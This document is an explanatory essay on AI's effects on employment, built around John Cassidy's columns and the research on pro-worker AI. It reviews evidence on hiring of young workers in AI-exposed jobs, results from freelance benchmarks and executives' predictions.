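Cassidy objects that such forecasts treat AI's course as fixed. According to Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's summary of the column, its main message is that AI's effect on work depends on the choices of companies and policymakers. One bad choice is so-so automation, which replaces workers while adding little to productivity. The IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts such "so-so" technology with tools that help workers do new things. Suppose that a chatbot costing $49,000 a year replaces a customer-service agent paid $50,000. The company gains $1,000, which is far too little to compensate the agent for losing $50,000. Imas and Trammell both doubted that this would be common, because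 AI good enough to replace software engineers would probably cost much less than the engineers do.

### What would make AI pro-worker?

As MIT confirms, the column drew on a paper by three of its economists. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change, mostly using electricians as their example:

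| Technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | May rise or fall | Little change |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Device that lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Unclear |
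| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises | Rises |

Only technology that creates new tasks clearly helps workers, because those tasks create demand for expertise that few people have yet. Even a better tool can reduce pay. If electricians can install cable twice as fast but the price of installation falls by more than half, they earn less.

The paper illustrates this with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the US is $79,000. The first guides an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for expertise. The second suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics and does their paperwork. It lets them solve harder problems but also helps junior mechanics compete with senior ones. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no existing workers to undercut.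 Acemoglu and colleagues admit that cases like the third are rare.

There is less evidence about real AI tools. Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time its engineers spend on maintenance reports, but nobody has data on what this did to wages. The historical evidence is stronger. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But after 1980 the new work was mostly professional, technical and managerial, while automation displaced mainly factory and clerical workers. Many of them lacked the education to move into the new work.

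### Why companies might not build it

If pro-worker AI is so productive, companies should want it without any help from governments. Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why they may not:

- **Bargaining power.** Managers may automate to weaken unions or well-paid staff, even if total output falls, because shareholders keep more of what remains.
- **Developers' habits.** The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation, and start-ups design products that fit the same market.
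- **Ideology.** Many AI researchers see machines that surpass people at everything as the field's highest goal.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies. The most practical is probably to use government spending in health care and education, since public insurance pays for 43% of US health spending and governments pay for 92% of school spending. Timothy Taylor, who discusses the paper sympathetically in Conversable Economist, cites electronic hospital records as a precedent. They spread from about 10% of US hospitals to nearly all in under a decade after a 2009 law offered incentives and penalties. Acemoglu and colleagues would also tax labour and machinery more equally, enforce competition law, give workers a say in how employers use AI and stop companies from training AI on people's expertise without paying them.

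The paper assumes that AI will remain too unreliable to replace most experts, and that machines able to do so are a long way off. Trammell and Patel make a strong argument against relying on this. They agree that governments can steer technology to some extent, but argue that if wages keep rising, a machine that can fully replace a worker will eventually be profitable, however expensive it is at first. If they are right, pro-worker AI could help workers for years or decades, but it couldn't protect wages permanently. The policies in Cassidy's March column would then delay the problem he described in his January column.

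### Is the idea clear enough to guide policy?

The economist Joshua Gans shares the paper's aims but says he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability tends to make it less valuable. Mass schooling likewise ended the advantage of the few who could read, yet nobody calls it bad for workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that they don't call expertise-levelling bad either. They call its effects mixed and say explicitly that a technology can be good for society without being pro-worker. They could add that the value of expertise depends on demand as well as scarcity, so new tasks can raise both the number of experts and their pay.

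Gans has a better point when he says that nobody can reliably predict which kind of technology a tool will turn out to be. He notes that the paper's AI assistant for teachers might let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. The paper's own examples support him. It describes an AI assistant that coaches cleaners as potentially pro-worker and the app through which Amazon manages its delivery drivers as not pro-worker, but suggests that the two probably use much the same technology. A government that subsidised tools like the cleaners' assistant could therefore end up funding tools like Amazon's app.

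He also complains that the nine policies have no obvious link to a market failure, which is only partly fair. Taxing labour and machinery equally would correct a bias in the tax code, and competition policy addresses the power of the large developers. Neither requires officials to judge whether a particular tool is pro-worker. But building AI expertise in government and relaxing job licensing are much less closely connected to the failures the paper describes.

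Gans was answering Acemoglu and colleagues, and Albrecht and Krier were answering Trammell and Patel. There are few direct responses to Cassidy, mainly the two approving student summaries and short notices from ICLE and MIT that he had cited their economists.

### What Cassidy favours

Cassidy's own proposals are less detailed than those of his sources. In May 2025 he told The Yale Review that "what we want is a new sort of social bargain", comparable to the one between business, labour and government after the Second World War. As he described that bargain to The UnPopulist, American car companies shared productivity gains with workers through higher wages, and the unions let managers run the business. He thinks this would be hard to repeat because the labour movement is now weak and countries would have to act together on matters such as taxing capital. AI might make it harder still, since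 workers have little to bargain with if their employer can do without them.

In the April 2026 session, Cassidy asked what would happen if labour's share of income fell towards 40% or even 30%. He thought politicians would not "sit back and take that" while democracy survived. He said the share had already dropped from about 65% to below 50% in 20 years, but that seems to overstate the fall. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the US share fell from 58% to 52% between 1981 and 2016.

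Cassidy named two possible responses. One is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He seems lukewarm about it, having told The Yale Review that it might make "monopoly tech capitalism" more palatable to the masses. The other is a sovereign wealth fund, which would own shares on the public's behalf, as Norway's does with its oil money. In the worked example with an elasticity of 2, a fund that owned a quarter of all capital could pay each worker $60,000 a year, as much as the original wage, before the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, though the hard part would be acquiring that much capital. Cassidy presented both responses mainly as predictions of what politicians would do. He expects capitalism to survive in a more regulated and more heavily taxed form, which he calls managed capitalism.

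That prediction depends on the damage being visible enough to make voters act. Cassidy says the rescue of the banks after 2008 was in a way too successful, because the worst was over within months and support for major reform faded. Imas has the same worry about AI. He says a sudden rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points would be a national emergency, but a slow loss of good jobs might not be. American telephone operators gradually lost their work to machines between about 1920 and 1940, and most found other jobs at lower pay.

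## What does the evidence on jobs show so far?

By late 2026, AI had not visibly reduced total employment in the US, but employers were hiring fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to it. Cassidy expected roughly this pattern, with slow change overall and faster change in a few occupations. Economists still disagree about how much AI has contributed to the drop in hiring of young workers.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

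The most discussed evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), a study of US payroll records by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They first released it in August 2025 and have since updated it to June 2026. The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

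Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in highly exposed jobs in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026. There would have been about 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others, so the shortfall is 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

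The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the records omit bonuses and shares. The handloom weavers' pay, by contrast, collapsed more than a decade before their numbers fell.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. One possible reason is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

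### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures describe a pattern but don't prove its cause. Several other things happened around the same time. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then slowed down. A 2022 tax change also stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it.

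Over-hiring and the tax change should mainly affect technology jobs, but the gap is almost the same excluding computer occupations and only slightly smaller excluding technology firms. Interest rates also don't explain the gap well, because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. None of these explanations easily accounts for the difference between younger and older workers, because a shock to an occupation should affect its older workers too.

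The economists then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Education is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the result could be due to chance. Perhaps the pandemic damaged students' education and made employers wary of recent graduates. But if AI replaces the knowledge that degrees provide, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, so education can't explain all of it.

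Timing is also a problem, since Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to the end of a pandemic boom. In their data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and lost that gain by November 2022. It then fell another 17 points, which the end of a boom wouldn't explain.

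Other researchers blame remote work, because managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, up from 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic, according to CBS News. New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of the rise to remote work, The Daily Upside reported in *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford result, which was about why some occupations employ fewer young people than others rather than about unemployment among all young graduates.

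The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points instead to low hiring in every industry, which hurts newcomers most. Low hiring explains why young people are doing worse than older people, but it doesn't as easily explain why young people in jobs exposed to AI are doing worse than other young people.

The 19% figure may also be too high for the country as a whole, because ADP's clients are not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. In their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the economists add that estimates comparing workers within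 the same firm, which earlier versions of the study led with, have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

AI is probably part of the explanation, since none of the alternatives accounts for the age pattern, the timing and the link to automation together. But AI could be well under half of the explanation.

### Do firms that use AI hire fewer people?

Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether workers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied actual use in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records and compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release.

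Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect of chatbots on pay or hours of more than 2% in either direction, and they found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day. Hiring and employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

Denmark has also seen a fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive it. This is some evidence against the view that AI is shutting young people out. AI could still be contributing, though. Firms that haven't adopted it might stop recruiting because they expect it to do the work soon, or they might lose business to firms that use AI and cut jobs as a result. In the US, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell most in the states where people use Claude most, although those states differ in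 many other ways.

The Danish records also stop in December 2024, before companies began buying AI agents on a large scale. They cover two years of chatbot use, which mainly rearranged work. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and many took on new ones, such as teachers checking homework for signs of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the early part of a J-curve, the same comparison Cassidy made for American manufacturers.

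Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab examined the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the most vulnerable occupations should be shrinking as a share of employment. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they reported that the mix had stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). An update on 14 October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

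However, the occupational mix is slow to reflect a drop in hiring. If accounting firms stop hiring juniors but keep their experienced accountants, accountants' share of the workforce barely changes for years.

### Why the total can stay stable

Most of these findings are compatible because young workers in exposed jobs are a small share of total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes at most about 0.6% of total employment (10% × 57% × 11%). Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period, so the loss is easy to miss.

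Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, did a similar calculation for workers under 30, who are about a quarter of all workers. A fall of roughly 8% in their number reduces the total by only 2%. They also found no matching rise in young people's unemployment in these occupations. Reduced hiring can do a lot of damage without raising the unemployment rate, because programmers who lose their jobs count as unemployed, but graduates who never become programmers may work in shops, stay at university or stop looking for work.

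### The official US figures

The unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026, and 2.6% for people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Professional and business services, which include much of the office work exposed to AI, had added 269,000 jobs in a year. The much smaller information sector had lost 33,000 in three months.

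Hiring was weaker in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs instead of adding the 90,000 economists had expected. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also reported that the government had lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000. The November loss is effectively zero, since the Bureau treats only changes of about 122,000 or more as statistically significant. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because 178,000 people left the labour force, as Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year, less than inflation of 3.7%.

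The labour force shrank by about 1 million over the year, so hiring could slow a lot without raising unemployment. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be affecting jobs in this way. That fits the payroll study, but retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a labour force, and the national totals can't separate these causes.

Unemployment among recent graduates is higher than it was before the pandemic, though it has lately fallen. The rate for those aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, then fell to 5.2% in the third quarter, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The New York Fed, which compiles the figures, put underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that don't normally require a degree, at 42.5%. That was the same as at the end of 2025, when it was the highest since 2020.

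Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026 because that year's graduating class might be the first to face widespread use of AI at work. Graduates' unemployment jumps every summer, so they compared June to August with the same months in the previous four years. They found no unusual rise, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Their survey covers about 60,000 households, but few include a new graduate, so it could miss a moderate effect.

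### Freelance writers and translators

Freelancers could feel the effects of AI sooner than employees, because a client can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research which found that, four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The larger fall in earnings suggests that the remaining work also paid less. Other research in the report found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%.

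These early results from online marketplaces don't show how many writers later found other clients or left the profession, and the chatbots of early 2023 were far weaker than current ones. None of Cassidy's four main pieces on AI is about creative freelancers. The workers he has named in interviews are programmers, doctors and teachers.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

In August 2025, Cassidy acknowledged that generative AI might not be all its promoters claimed. Two months later, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) provided good evidence for his doubts with the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The best agent produced work that evaluators judged at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

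In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. Cassidy's doubts about what AI could do were reasonable when he wrote but are now out of date. These scores don't address his doubts about how quickly companies would profit from it.

A small calculation shows why this progress could affect freelancers suddenly. Suppose a project costs $600 from a freelancer, while an AI attempt costs $20 to run and $100 of someone's time to check. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. The average cost of trying AI first is then:

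- **2.5% success:** $705, so the client shouldn't bother.
- **21% success:** $594, which barely saves anything.
- **41.3% success:** $472, a saving of about a fifth.

In the last case the freelancer loses 41% of the orders, even though AI still fails most of the time.

An employee is harder to replace than a freelancer, whose projects arrive with a written brief and a clear end. The client has already decided what to make, gathered the files and agreed a price. Employees do much of that work themselves. They also notice when the brief is wrong, deal with colleagues and take responsibility for mistakes months later. An AI that could complete 41% of an employee's projects might let a team of five manage with four, or let the same five take on more work, and the index doesn't measure which the employer would choose.

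### What the executives predicted

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Even 10% unemployment would put about 10 million more Americans out of work than in October 2026, and the rise would be about ten times the peak rise in Goldman's central forecast. So far, the payroll study shows an 11% fall among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs, and overall unemployment has barely moved, though the period Amodei gave runs until 2030.

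Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Because he was talking about tasks, he could be right even if most office workers keep their jobs.

Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has since said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. They also quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argues that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. If he is right, AI can explain little of the 15% shortfall that young workers already faced in July 2025, unless employers were cutting back in anticipation. Most of the data in these studies would also come from before AI could replace many people.
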